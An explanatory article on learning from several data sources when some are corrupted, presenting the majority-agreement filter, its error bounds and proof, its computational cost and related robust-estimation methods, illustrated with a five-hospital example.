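# Filtering training data by majority agreement: how to find trustworthy sources without knowing which are corrupted

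## Why not simply pool all the data?

Majority-based filtering trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources when some of the sources may be faulty or manipulated and the learner does not know which. It keeps the datasets that are close to at least half of the others and trains the model on them together. The method belongs to robust learning, the part of learning theory concerned with what a learner can achieve when some of its training data are wrong. The obvious alternative is to train on all the data combined.

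Data often come from many sources because good data are expensive. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) point out in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* that a single expert often cannot label enough examples, so practitioners turn to crowdsourcing platforms, websites or other parties in the same field. In *FLEA*, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) give the example of large hospital chains, which receive data from many separate locations. Quality varies between sources because two laboratories may measure the same genes with different devices, and a crowd worker may be careless or hostile.

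Suppose five hospitals each contribute 1,000 patient records to train a classifier, a model that sorts patients into "needs follow-up" and "no follow-up". Each record holds some measurements (the input, x) and the right answer (the label, y). Three of the hospitals deliver accurate records. At the fourth, faulty export software garbles some of the labels, and an intruder has rewritten the fifth hospital's file. The person training the classifier can see which hospital each record came from but doesn't know which two hospitals are bad. They also don't have a reference set, a small dataset known to be clean, which Konstantinov and Lampert's 2019 method needed.

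Each hospital is a source, meaning a party that supplies one identifiable dataset. There are N sources with m examples each; here N = 5 and m = 1,000. A clean source supplies unaltered examples drawn independently from a distribution D, which for now is the same for all clean sources. A corrupted source may supply anything, including data not drawn from any distribution. The corrupted fraction α is the share of sources that are corrupted, here 2/5 = 0.4.

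### What pooling achieves with clean data

A learner picks its model from a hypothesis class H, a set of candidates fixed in advance, such as all linear classifiers. The number that matters in the end is a model's risk, its expected error on future patients:

R(h) = probability that h(x) ≠ y, for a new example (x, y) from D.

The learner cannot compute the risk because it does not know D, but it can compute the empirical risk R̂(h), the share of examples in a given dataset that h gets wrong. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model in H with the lowest empirical risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe the training set as a window through which the learner gets partial information about D. A larger sample usually gives a more accurate picture of D.

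The estimation error s(n) puts a number on how faithful. With n clean examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ,

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ s(n) for every h in H at once,

and s(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The words "at once" are important. The learner chooses its model after looking at the data, so a bound for one model named beforehand would not cover the model it ends up with.

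The case for pooling follows from this bound. Let ĥ be the model with the lowest empirical risk and h* the model with the lowest true risk. Then R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + s(n) ≤ R̂(h*) + s(n) ≤ R(h*) + 2s(n). The bound gives the first and last inequalities, and the middle one holds because ĥ minimises the empirical risk. The learner loses at most 2s(n) against the best model in the class, and increasing n lowers this limit. In many common settings s(n) falls roughly as 1/√n. If it were exactly 1/√n, s(n) would be about 0.032 for a hospital training alone on 1,000 records and 0.014 for five such hospitals pooling clean data. Iofinova and colleagues see no drawback to merging when all sources are clean and similar. Lampert (2023), in *Robust Learning from Multiple Sources*, says that merging works perfectly in that case but can "fail miserably" when some sources are unreliable.

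The reason for the failure is visible in the pooled empirical risk, which is a weighted average:

R̂(h) = (1 − α) · R̂(h) on the clean sources + α · R̂(h) on the corrupted sources.

More data per hospital brings the first term closer to (1 − α) · R(h). The second term stays wherever the corruption puts it.

Not every corruption does damage this way. If two hospitals swapped the labels of all their diabetic patients, and had as many diabetics as everyone else, the correct records would still outnumber the wrong ones by three to two, and a pooled classifier would probably learn the right answer. Pooling is also a kind of vote, but it counts records rather than hospitals, so it fails when wrong records outnumber correct ones for some group of patients. Suppose 10 percent of patients are diabetic, so that the three clean hospitals hold about 300 correct records of them, and the fourth hospital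 runs a diabetes clinic and contributes 500, all mislabelled. Most of the records of diabetics are then wrong, even though nobody intended it. An intruder can do the same on purpose, for whichever patients he likes.

### The limits for a single dataset

How bad can it get? For a single dataset the answer is old. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary, a worst-case stand-in for everything that might go wrong with the data. Each example independently falls into the adversary's hands with probability α, and the adversary may replace it with anything, knowing the true labelling rule, the distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. They proved that a learner who wants error below ε can tolerate only a rate of corruption below ε/(1 + ε). Turned round, no learner can guarantee an error below

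α/(1 − α).

The result holds for any learning algorithm, however much data and computing time it has, and for any hypothesis class that meets a very weak condition. Kearns and Li interpret it to mean that 90 percent accuracy requires fewer than about 10 percent of the examples to be corrupted.

The proof constructs two possible truths that the learner cannot tell apart. In a simplified version, the two truths differ only in how they label one kind of patient, who makes up a share p of the population. Correctly labelled records of this kind of patient make up (1 − α)p of the data. The adversary uses its whole share of the data, α, for records of the same kind of patient with the opposite label. When p = α/(1 − α), the two labels are equally common, and the data look the same whichever truth holds. The learner has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it mislabels a share p of the population.

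*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) gives the adversary more freedom. It sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace, up to a share of about α. The limit rises to 2α for any class with at least two different models, because the adversary can choose which examples to remove. If the disputed patient's records make up a share 2α of the data, the adversary relabels half of them, which uses up exactly α and leaves the two labels evenly split. The first adversary, by contrast, corrupts a random subset of the examples rather than one it chooses (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*).

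Both limits apply to deterministic classifiers, which always give the same answer for the same patient. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that the limits are lower for classifiers that may randomise their answers. The best achievable error is then half of α/(1 − α) against Kearns and Li's adversary. Against the stronger adversary it is 1.5α, or α if the learner knows how the unlabelled inputs are distributed. Blanc also observes that the 2α argument depends on a single input that appears many times in the data, and that without such frequent inputs a deterministic classifier can do about as well as a randomised one. The new limits are all still proportional to α, and more data does not remove them.

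When α is small, an error floor of this kind may be acceptable. With one bad source in a hundred, the two deterministic limits are about 1 and 2 percent, and Blanc notes that plain empirical risk minimisation roughly attains them. With two bad hospitals in five, the limits are 67 and 80 percent, both worse than the 50 percent error expected from flipping a coin.

### Two adversaries for many sources

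The hospital case differs from the single dataset in one respect that might seem to help. Whatever has gone wrong is confined to certain hospitals, and cannot touch a record in the other three. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, made this precise with two adversaries. ("PAC", for "probably approximately correct", is the standard framework in which a learner must come close to the best model with high probability.)

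The fixed-set adversary controls a set of sources that is fixed before any data is drawn. It can read every dataset, know the learning algorithm and coordinate its changes across the sources it controls, but it cannot change the others. Konstantinov and colleagues have in mind a group of collaborating parties, some of which hackers have compromised. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, so it includes both the faulty software at the fourth hospital and the intruder at the fifth.

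The flexible-set adversary sees all the data before choosing which sources to alter, up to a given number. This makes it strictly stronger than an adversary that must choose sources before seeing the data, because it can do harm merely by choosing which data to destroy. If one hospital had recorded an unusually large number of patients with an uncommon condition, the adversary could overwrite that hospital's file, and the remaining clean data would no longer be a fair sample. The flexible-set adversary resembles Bshouty and colleagues' adversary, but alters whole datasets instead of single examples.

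In both cases α is the share of sources that the adversary may alter.

### Why merging fails even against the weaker adversary

It would be reasonable to hope that the fixed-set adversary is weak enough for pooling to survive. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that it is not. Their theorem concerns any learner that first merges the sources and then runs some single-dataset method, however sophisticated, on the result. The hypothesis class need only contain two models that agree on one input and disagree on another. For any number of sources, any number of examples per source and any fixed set of corrupted sources, there is a distribution on which some model in the class makes no errors at all, and a fixed-set adversary under which

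R(learned model) > α/(8(1 − α)) with probability greater than 1/20.

The number of examples m does not appear in the bound.

The proof uses a world with two kinds of patient, one common and one rare. Two models, one of which is correct, both assign "no follow-up" to the common patient. For the rare patient, model A assigns "follow-up" and model B assigns "no follow-up". The rare patient has probability α/(2(1 − α)), which is under 3 percent when α is 0.05. At the hospitals' α of 0.4 it is one third, so this kind of patient is no longer really rare.

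The three clean hospitals hold 3,000 records, of which some number C, about 1,000, show the rare patient with the correct label. The adversary controls 2,000 records. It uses C of them to show the rare patient with the wrong label and the rest to show common patients with the correct label. The probability of the rare patient was chosen so that the wrongly labelled records would fit. On average, C is half the number of records the adversary controls, whatever the values of N and m.

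Pooling merges the five hospitals' files into one dataset. If A is true, the merged data contains C "follow-up" records from the clean hospitals and C "no follow-up" records from the corrupted ones. If B is true, the "no follow-up" records come from the clean hospitals and the "follow-up" records from the corrupted ones. The merged data is the same in both cases, so the learner returns the same model, which is wrong about the rare patient in one of them. The merged data would still be identical with a million records per hospital.

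For the hospitals, the bound guarantees only a risk above 8 percent with probability above 5 percent, because its constants have to hold even for tiny datasets. With 1,000 records per hospital, the adversary is practically certain to have enough room for its attack. Under at least one of the two truths, the learner then misjudges a third of all patients with probability at least one half.

If we restore the hospital names to the records, the tie disappears. Three hospitals give the rare patient one label and two give the other, so even a simple majority vote among hospitals gets the right answer. The adversary can write anything into two hospitals' files, but it can't change the labels in a third.

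Lampert points out that learning from several sources is no easier than learning from one, but the adversary's task is harder because its changes have to respect the boundaries between sources. The theorem shows that this restriction only helps a learner that keeps track of which source each example came from. The fixed-set adversary already respects those boundaries and still defeats every learner that merges the data first.

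A learner that keeps track of which source each example came from can avoid the error floor. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that, as long as fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, there is a learner whose risk approaches that of the best model in the class as m, the number of examples per source, grows. This holds against either adversary and for every class whose estimation error goes to zero. The result depends on m growing. Lampert notes that if every source supplied a single example, the problem would be the same as learning from one corrupted dataset, and the old limits would apply.

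## How does the majority filter decide which sources to keep?

The learner with which Konstantinov and colleagues proved this result is ordinary empirical risk minimisation with the majority filter in front of it. Besides the data, the filter needs a way to measure the distance between two datasets and a threshold θ, the distance below which two datasets count as agreeing. The distance is small when every model in the hypothesis class has about the same error on both datasets, and θ has to leave room for the chance differences between clean samples. In the form in which Lampert presents it, the procedure runs as follows:

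1. Compute the distance between every two datasets, N(N − 1)/2 distances in all.
2. For each source, count its neighbours, meaning the other sources whose datasets lie within θ of its own.
3. Put the source in the trusted set if it has at least ⌊N/2⌋ neighbours, where ⌊N/2⌋ is half of N, rounded down.
4. Merge the data of all trusted sources.
5. Train on the merged data as usual, by empirical risk minimisation.

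Steps 4 and 5 simply pool the data. The theorem against merging does not apply, because the learner uses the boundaries between sources before removing them. The filter checks each source separately instead of clustering them, and it counts a neighbour whether or not that neighbour ends up in the trusted set.

### The five hospitals

Call the hospitals A to E. A, B and C are clean, and their datasets lie 0.03 to 0.05 apart. Let θ be 0.10. With N = 5, a hospital needs two neighbours to stay in. Suppose that the faulty software at D and the intruder at E have altered the two files in different ways, and that the distances (invented for this example) come out like this:

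| | A | B | C | D | E | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2 |
| B | 0.03 | – | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 2 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.05 | – | 0.24 | 0.38 | 2 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | – | 0.45 | 0 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 | – | 0 |

The filter keeps A, B and C and drops D and E entirely, so the learner also loses whatever correct records D and E still held. The loss of accuracy is moderate. If the estimation error is 1/√n, it is 0.018 with the remaining 3,000 records, compared with 0.014 with five clean hospitals.

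Lampert goes through four situations of this kind. With the hospitals' numbers, the neighbour counts are:

| Situation | A, B, C | D | E | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five clean | 4 each | 4 | 4 | all five |
| D and E altered differently | 2 each | 0 | 0 | A, B, C |
| D and E altered alike | 2 each | 1 | 1 | A, B, C |
| D altered slightly, E heavily | 3 each | 3 | 0 | A, B, C, D |

When all five hospitals are clean, all ten distances are between 0.03 and 0.05, and the learner trains on the same 5,000 records it would use without the filter.

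Suppose D and E are altered in the same way, which is called a consistent manipulation, so that the two datasets are 0.02 apart and each is 0.40 from all the others. The majority filter rejects both because each has only the other as a neighbour, and a dataset needs two neighbours to be kept. A method that looked for the best-matching datasets would pick D and E, since no other pair agrees so closely.

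In the last row, D's file has changed so little that it lies 0.08 from each clean hospital, while E is unchanged from the matrix. D now has three neighbours, so the filter keeps it. This manipulation is camouflaged, meaning that it leaves the dataset close to the clean ones under the chosen distance. In Lampert's own version, all the manipulated datasets look like the originals, and the filter keeps every dataset.

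The filter keeps A, B and C throughout, because the distances among them depend only on their own files, which the adversary cannot change. The adversary can give the clean hospitals extra neighbours by rewriting D and E, but it can't remove the two that each already has.

### Why half?

The rule assumes that fewer than half of the N sources are corrupted, so at least ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 are clean. For example, at least three out of five sources are clean, or four out of six. If θ is large enough that all clean datasets lie within θ of one another, each clean source has all the other clean sources as neighbours. Each then has at least ⌊N/2⌋ neighbours, so the filter keeps every clean source.

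A corrupted source cannot reach the required number of neighbours through other corrupted sources alone. Among five sources, at most two are corrupted, so a corrupted source has at most one corrupted neighbour and needs a clean one to reach the required two. Among six sources, still at most two are corrupted, but the required number is three, so at least two neighbours must be clean. In general, a corrupted source needs at least one clean neighbour when the number of sources is odd and at least two when it is even, and one is enough for the proof that the trusted set is safe to train on.

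Corrupted sources can still count towards each other's majority. If D and E are altered alike, each is one of the two neighbours the other needs. The filter then keeps both if each is within 0.10 of just one clean hospital, even if the other two clean hospitals are further away.

When N is odd, no other required number of neighbours would work in every case. If the hospitals needed three neighbours, the filter would drop A, B and C whenever D and E are both far away. If they needed only one, the filter would keep D and E when they agreed with each other. When N is even, the requirement could be one lower. With six sources, requiring two neighbours instead of three would still keep every clean source and drop two corrupted sources that agree only with each other. An exact tie between clean and corrupted sources, which the assumption rules out, is possible only when N is even. If there were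 three clean sources and three corrupted ones that agreed among themselves, each source would have two neighbours instead of the required three, and the filter would keep nothing.

### What the learner has to know

The required number of neighbours is the same whether none or two of the hospitals are corrupted, so the learner does not need to know α. It also does not need a list of suspects or a reference set. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) considers a similar situation in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. The learner knows where each example came from but not which sources are reliable, and a hostile source may corrupt everything it supplies. The method assumes that more sources support the behaviour the learner wants than support any single unwanted behaviour, so it does not need a clean majority.

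The same procedure works for every α below one half, so a learner can use it as a precaution. Konstantinov and colleagues point out that when all sources are clean, the error bound shrinks at the same rate as for ordinary learning from all Nm examples. By contrast, FLEA, the method of Iofinova and colleagues, ranks the sources by how well they agree with the others and keeps a fixed share of them. That share is just over half by default, so FLEA would keep only three of five hospitals even if all five were clean.

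A learner who knows the number of clean sources, K, can set a stricter threshold of K − 1 neighbours, because each clean source has K − 1 clean neighbours. Iofinova and colleagues used this version of the threshold filter when they compared it with FLEA. In their experiments with 51 sources, five of them corrupted, the filter required 45 neighbours instead of 25.

Konstantinov and colleagues call a source trusted when it should be safe to train on, either because nobody manipulated it or because the manipulation is too small to do damage. Iofinova and colleagues call an alteration benign if it doesn't harm the properties they measure, and malignant if it may. The hospital whose file lies 0.08 from the clean ones is in the trusted set although someone altered its records, so its administrators would be wrong to conclude that they had no intruder. Being dropped doesn't prove bad intent either,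 since D's only fault was its export software.

### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of distances grows with the square of the number of sources. Five hospitals need 10 comparisons, 51 sources need 1,275, and a thousand sources need 499,500. Konstantinov and colleagues use a distance called discrepancy, which requires training a classifier for each comparison. Lampert's method is to flip every label in one of the two datasets, merge it with the other, and find the model with the lowest error on the merged data. The lower that error, the further apart the datasets are.

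Each of these classifiers trains on 2m examples, so the classifiers for all pairs train on a total of N(N − 1)m examples, counting repeats. That is N − 1 times as many as the sources contain. For the hospitals, the total is 20,000 records, compared with the 5,000 they hold. With a thousand sources, it would be 999 times the size of the whole collection.

How much the comparisons between sources add to the total running time depends on the training method, as Iofinova and colleagues note. If training time grows in proportion to the data, the comparisons take far longer than the final training run. If it grows with the square of the data, the two take time of the same order, and if it grows faster still, the final run on the merged data takes most of the time. The running time is manageable for a few dozen sources and simple models. One run of their experiments across the baseline methods,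 with linear classifiers and at most 51 sources, took between three minutes and three hours on two processor cores. The researchers say that thousands of sources would be a problem and suggest that randomisation might solve it, but they leave the details to future work.

Konstantinov and colleagues' guarantee does not account for computing time. It assumes that the exact distance between datasets is available, but Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that this distance is hard to compute in general. They give the first provably efficient tests for a restricted version, which measures discrepancy relative to one fixed classifier. Such a test could make each comparison faster, but it would not reduce the number of comparisons, and the majority filter has no fixed classifier when it compares datasets.

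### Fewer comparisons

Some methods avoid this quadratic growth in related problems. Most of them deal with model updates, the parameter changes that participants send when they train a model together without sharing their data.

Each participant can be compared with a random few instead of with all the others. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025), each participant fetches the models of a small random group of peers in every round. The group only has to be large enough that corrupted peers are very unlikely to form a majority in it. For a fixed corrupted fraction α, that size grows with the logarithm of the number of participants. For a single round with a fifth of the participants corrupted and 99 percent confidence, the paper's formula for a sufficient size gives 193 peers out of a thousand participants and 227 out of ten thousand.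 If the same numbers held for datasets, they would save about 60 percent of the comparisons for a thousand sources and 95 percent for ten thousand. The saving disappears as α approaches one half. At α = 0.4 the formula gives 1,241 peers, so a thousand participants would not be enough.

*SABLE* (2023), a method for combining encrypted updates, reduces the number of participants instead. If at most f participants are corrupted, any 2f + 1 of them contain an honest majority, so at each step the server draws that many at random and ignores the rest. With 20 corrupted sources in a thousand, the learner would need only 41 sources, which reduces the number of comparisons from 499,500 to 820. But the learner has to know f, which the majority filter does not require, and the reduction shrinks as f grows. With 400 corrupted sources, it would have to draw 801. The idea also suits updates better than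 datasets, because the server draws a new group at every step, whereas a learner that filters once and keeps 41 sources would lose the data from the other 959.

A learner could also merge sources before comparing them. *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) describes bucketing, a technique of Karimireddy and colleagues that averages updates in random groups and then compares the averages. With datasets, this would mean merging a thousand sources into 500 random pairs. That cuts the number of comparisons to 124,750, each on twice as much data, so the total work falls by about half. But one corrupted source spoils its whole group, so in the worst case pairing doubles the corrupted share, for example from 0.25 to one half.

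Some kinds of data can be filtered without pairwise comparison. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) treats each update as a point in space and removes outlying points step by step until the spread of the remaining points stabilizes. The running time is roughly proportional to the number of updates, and the method needs no preset threshold. However, it works on lists of numbers of equal length, so it does not apply to a dataset of patient records.

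The proposal closest to the hospitals' problem is *Data Distribution Valuation* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which aims to help a buyer who has seen a sample from each of several data vendors. It measures how far each sample lies from an equal mixture of all the samples, so N vendors need only N comparisons. Computing this distance doesn't require training a classifier. The method ranks the vendors but doesn't select a trusted set.

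This yardstick is weak because it contains the corrupted data. Suppose E's file lies 0.40 from the clean hospitals, and D's file is half clean records and half records like E's, which puts it 0.20 from the clean hospitals and 0.20 from E. Ignoring chance differences, the mixture of all five files is then 70 percent clean and 30 percent like E. The clean hospitals lie 0.12 from the mixture and E lies 0.28 from it, but D lies only 0.08 from it and so ranks as the best of the five. The majority filter needs ten comparisons instead of five, but it drops D because D has no neighbours.

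## Why is a source that agrees with the majority safe to train on?

The filter may keep a dataset in which an intruder has written every record. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that such a dataset can do only limited harm, as long as the clean sources are in the majority and share one distribution. Write k for the number of clean sources, so that k = (1 − α)N. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

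R(learned model) − R(h*) ≤ 2s(km) + 6α · s(m),

where h* is again the best model in the class. The left-hand side is the excess risk, the accuracy that the learner loses against that best model. The bound holds for anything the adversary writes into the corrupted sources.

### The proof

The proof uses the exact definition of discrepancy. If R̂ᵢ(h) is the empirical risk of model h on source i, the discrepancy between sources i and j is

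d(i, j) = the largest value of |R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)| over all models h in H.

Even a clean dataset can be unrepresentative by chance. The proof allows each clean source a probability of δ/(2N) of missing its bound s(m), and the merged clean data a probability of δ/2 of missing the bound s(km). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every clean source estimates the risk of every model to within s(m), and the merged clean data estimate it to within s(km). The rest of the argument involves no probability.

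Take two clean sources, i and j. Each is within s(m) of the true risk, so for every model h

|R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)| ≤ |R̂ᵢ(h) − R(h)| + |R(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)| ≤ 2s(m).

Konstantinov and colleagues therefore set the threshold θ at 2s(m). All clean sources are then neighbours, and the filter keeps them all. The hospitals' threshold of 0.10 corresponds to s(m) = 0.05.

Now suppose that the filter also keeps a corrupted source i. At least one of its neighbours is clean, because the other corrupted sources are too few to make up the required number. Call that neighbour j. By the triangle inequality,

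|R̂ᵢ(h) − R(h)| ≤ |R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)| + |R̂ⱼ(h) − R(h)| ≤ 2s(m) + s(m) = 3s(m).

This step doesn't depend on where the corrupted records came from. For the hospitals, 3s(m) is 0.15. The intruder can't make a model with a true risk of 0.30 look perfect, because the filter drops the forged file if the model errs on fewer than 15 percent of its records. The slightly altered version of hospital D, which lay 0.08 from each clean hospital, can misstate a model's risk by at most 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13.

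What remains is to average over the trusted set. All sources have the same size, so the empirical risk on the merged data is the plain average of the empirical risks on the kept sources. Let b be the number of corrupted sources among them. The merged data then misstate the risk of any model by at most

k/(k + b) · s(km) + b/(k + b) · 3s(m) ≤ s(km) + 3α · s(m).

The inequality holds because b/(k + b) is largest, and equals α, when the filter keeps every corrupted source. The same three-part comparison of ĥ and h* that gave 2s(n) for clean data shows that empirical risk minimisation at most doubles this kind of error. Doubling s(km) + 3α · s(m) gives the theorem.

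The first term is s(km) rather than the larger s(m) because the filter keeps all the clean sources, so their merged data are an ordinary random sample of km examples. If the filter kept only some of the clean sources and chose them based on the data, the merged sample might be biased.

### More sources or larger ones

If s(n) falls as 1/√n, the excess risk is at most of the following order, leaving out constants and logarithms:

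1/√(km) + α/√m.

The first part is the error of a learner that has all the clean data and nothing else. The second is α times the error of a learner that has a single source. If the corrupted fraction stays the same, adding sources shrinks only the first part, while adding examples to every source shrinks both.

Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid some slowdown in proportion to α. Bounds of nearly the same form exist for methods that combine model updates.

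For binary classifiers the estimation error has a more explicit form:

s(n) = C√(d/n) + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the models in the class can label in every possible way. The second part of the bound then contains a term of order α√(d/m), which grows with d, so a corrupted source that the filter keeps can cause more distortion when the class is richer.

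Suppose that ten sources hold 2,500 examples each, that two of them are corrupted, and that s(n) is exactly 1/√n. Then s(m) = 0.02. The eight clean sources hold 20,000 examples, so s(km) is about 0.007. The bound is

2 × 0.0071 + 6 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.014 + 0.024 = 0.038.

The two corrupted sources account for more than half of the total. With a hundred sources, twenty of them corrupted, the bound would be 0.028, and it would stay above 0.024 no matter how many more sources were added in the same proportion. With ten sources of 10,000 examples each, it would be 0.019. If a learner merges all the sources, however, the theorem against merging shows that at α = 0.2 an adversary can keep the learner's risk above 0.031 with probability greater than 1/20, no matter how many examples each source has.

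Larger sources help this much only because the clean sources share one distribution. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) consider sources that have the same best classifier but differ in how informative they are about it. They prove that when there are very many such sources, no learner can in general match one that knows which sources are the most informative, however many examples each source supplies.

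### Is joining better than training alone?

A hospital that is sure of its own records could ignore the other nine and train on its own 2,500 examples, with an excess risk of at most 2s(m) = 0.040. The filter's guarantee is barely better, at 0.038. Konstantinov and colleagues see their rate as a reason to cooperate, since for "reasonably small α" an honest party gains by sharing its data even when some of the others are malicious.

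How small α must be depends on the constants. If s(n) is proportional to 1/√n, then s(km) = s(m)/√k. Dividing both bounds by 2s(m), and ignoring logarithms, the filter has the better guarantee only if

1/√((1 − α)N) + 3α < 1.

The left-hand side is the filter's bound as a multiple of the bound for one source known to be clean:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
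| N = 10 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| N = 100 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.33 |
| N = 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1.24 |

If at least a third of the sources are corrupted, 3α alone is at least 1, so the condition fails however many sources there are. It can also fail when there are too few sources. With one corrupted source, the minimum is six sources.

The method may do better than these figures, which describe only the bound. One simplification in the proof replaces the factor k/(k + b) with 1. Keeping the factor would lower the bound in the example from 0.038 to 0.035, but the limit of one third would remain. A bigger reason the method may do better is that the bound covers the worst case, in which every corrupted source passes the filter and they all misstate the same models' risks as much as they can.

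In the five-hospital example, the filter's output gives a much lower bound on excess risk than the theorem alone. With s(m) = 0.05 and α = 0.4, the theorem's bound is 0.18, compared with 0.10 for one clean hospital training alone. But the filter kept exactly three hospitals. At least three of the five are clean, and with probability at least 1 − δ the filter keeps every clean one, so the three it kept are the clean ones. With no corrupted data left, the bound falls to 2s(3m), or about 0.058. The learner can deduce this without knowing α, provided its assumption of a clean majority is correct.

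Some of the cost does belong to the method, at least in a related problem. Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, study how to estimate the average of d-dimensional data that follow a normal distribution around an unknown centre. They consider all methods that give each dataset a score, keep the datasets with the best scores and average them, and they list the majority filter as an example. When d is large, and at least as large as the number of sources, an adversary can push the error of any such method to at least

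α√(d/m)/(8√5), or about 0.056 · α√(d/m),

with probability at least 1/4. The lower limit that applies to every method is only of order α/√m, without the factor √d. An algorithm that Tian and colleagues propose, which filters gradients instead of whole datasets, comes close to that limit in many cases.

The factor √d has a rough geometric explanation. In many dimensions, each clean dataset's average misses the centre by about the same distance but in a different direction, so the errors largely cancel. The adversary can place all its datasets at that distance from the centre in a single direction. Its datasets are then no further from the clean ones than the clean ones are from each other, but their errors don't cancel.

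Some error proportional to α is therefore unavoidable in this problem. But the constant is so small that the result doesn't settle whether the filter stops being worthwhile at one third. A learner with a single clean dataset would typically have an error of about √(d/m), many times the error that the adversary can always cause.

### An adversary that chooses its targets late

So far, the corrupted sources were fixed before the data was drawn. The flexible-set adversary picks them afterwards, so the datasets it leaves uncorrupted may be a biased selection.

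The repair is to require both bounds to hold for every choice the adversary might make. The bound s(m) must now hold for all N original datasets, since any of them might survive. This doesn't loosen the bound, because the proof had already divided the allowed failure probability by N. The bound s(km) must hold for every group of k sources that the adversary might leave untouched. With ten sources, two of them corrupted, there are 45 such groups, and each gets 1/45 of the earlier failure probability. In that one term, 95 percent confidence against an adversary that chooses late therefore gives the same error as 99.9 percent confidence against one that corrupts a fixed set. Estimation error usually depends on the logarithm of the failure probability, so the increase is moderate for ten sources. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

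With many sources the price is more noticeable. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with N, so its logarithm grows in proportion to N and cancels the benefit of having more sources. Konstantinov and colleagues arrive at a rate of

1/√(km) + α^(1/4)/√m.

The change matters mainly when α is small. For α = 0.01 the fourth root is 0.32, so the second part falls much more slowly as corruption becomes rarer. They suspected that the fourth root was an artefact of their proof, and it does come from a generous estimate of the number of groups. Using the standard estimate for the logarithm of that number, αN · ln(e/α), replaces the fourth root with a square root, up to logarithmic factors.

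### An older principle

The core of the proof is much older than the filter and applies to any metric space, meaning any collection of objects with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose we have several estimates of an unknown object, and more than half of them lie within ε of the truth. Then any estimate that lies within 2ε of more than half of the estimates, counting itself, lies within 3ε of the truth.

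An estimate is good if it is within ε of the truth. Most estimates are good, and most are within 2ε of the chosen one. Two majorities of the same group must overlap, so at least one good estimate is within 2ε of the chosen one. The chosen estimate is therefore within 3ε of the truth. An estimate within 2ε of a majority always exists, because any two good estimates are within 2ε of each other.

Suppose five hospitals report the percentage of their patients who are diabetic, where the true figure is 10 and ε is 1. They report 10, 10, 11, 13 and 13. The first three reports are good. Each 13 is within 2 of three of the five reports (the 11 and both 13s), so both pass the test. They are off by exactly 3ε, so the factor of 3 cannot be smaller for this rule.

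The majority filter applies the same rule to estimates of the whole risk function, which gives every model's true risk. Each dataset provides one such estimate, and the discrepancy between two datasets is the distance between their estimates. Here ε is s(m), so the rule's threshold of 2ε becomes 2s(m). The filter requires a source to have ⌊N/2⌋ neighbours within that threshold. Together with the source itself, these make up just over half of all N sources.

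The idea goes back to a 1983 book on optimisation by Nemirovsky and Yudin, who wanted to make an unreliable estimate reliable and had no adversary in mind. A statistician splits a sample into groups, computes an estimate from each and relies on most of them being good. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (Minsker, 2015) gives a form of their rule that picks the first estimate within 2ε of more than half of the estimates, so one has to know ε to apply it.

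Hsu and Sabato (2013), in *Loss Minimization and Parameter Estimation with Heavy Tails*, removed that requirement. They draw a ball around each estimate, just large enough to contain more than half of all the estimates, and select the estimate with the smallest ball. The ball around a good estimate has a radius of at most 2ε, so the smallest ball does too, and the same argument shows that the selected estimate is within 3ε of the true value. If each estimate is independently good with probability at least 2/3, their formula shows that 54 groups suffice for 95 percent confidence. The method is useful for data with occasional extreme values, which can ruin an ordinary average.

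Minsker, Srivastava and colleagues (2014), in *Robust and scalable Bayes via a median of subset posterior measures*, call the selected point the metric median. It is always one of the original points, and finding it requires only the distances between pairs of points. They use medians of this kind to combine the results of separate statistical analyses, each run on a different part of the data. Their version of the guarantee also allows for outliers "of arbitrary nature", which makes their setting similar to the problem of corrupted sources.

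Other medians can do better than a factor of 3 if the space has more structure. Minsker studies the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the estimates. In ordinary Euclidean space, its factor approaches 1 when nearly all the estimates are good. *Robust Estimation in metric spaces* (Kim, Park and Bhattacharya, 2025) extends this result to a family of curved spaces that includes certain spaces of evolutionary trees.

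These methods all return one estimate, whereas the filter keeps many datasets. In the example with the five percentages, the metric median is 10 or 11, while the filter would keep all five reports and average them to 11.4. For training a model, keeping many datasets usually gives the better guarantee. If a learner selected a single dataset by the metric median, the risk measured on that dataset could be off by up to 3s(m) for each model, so the learner's excess risk could be as high as 6s(m). In the example with ten sources, that is 0.12, compared with the filter's bound of 0.038. The filter's bound is lower because the 3s(m) error applies only to the corrupted share of the data, and the chance errors of the clean sources partly cancel when the filter merges them.

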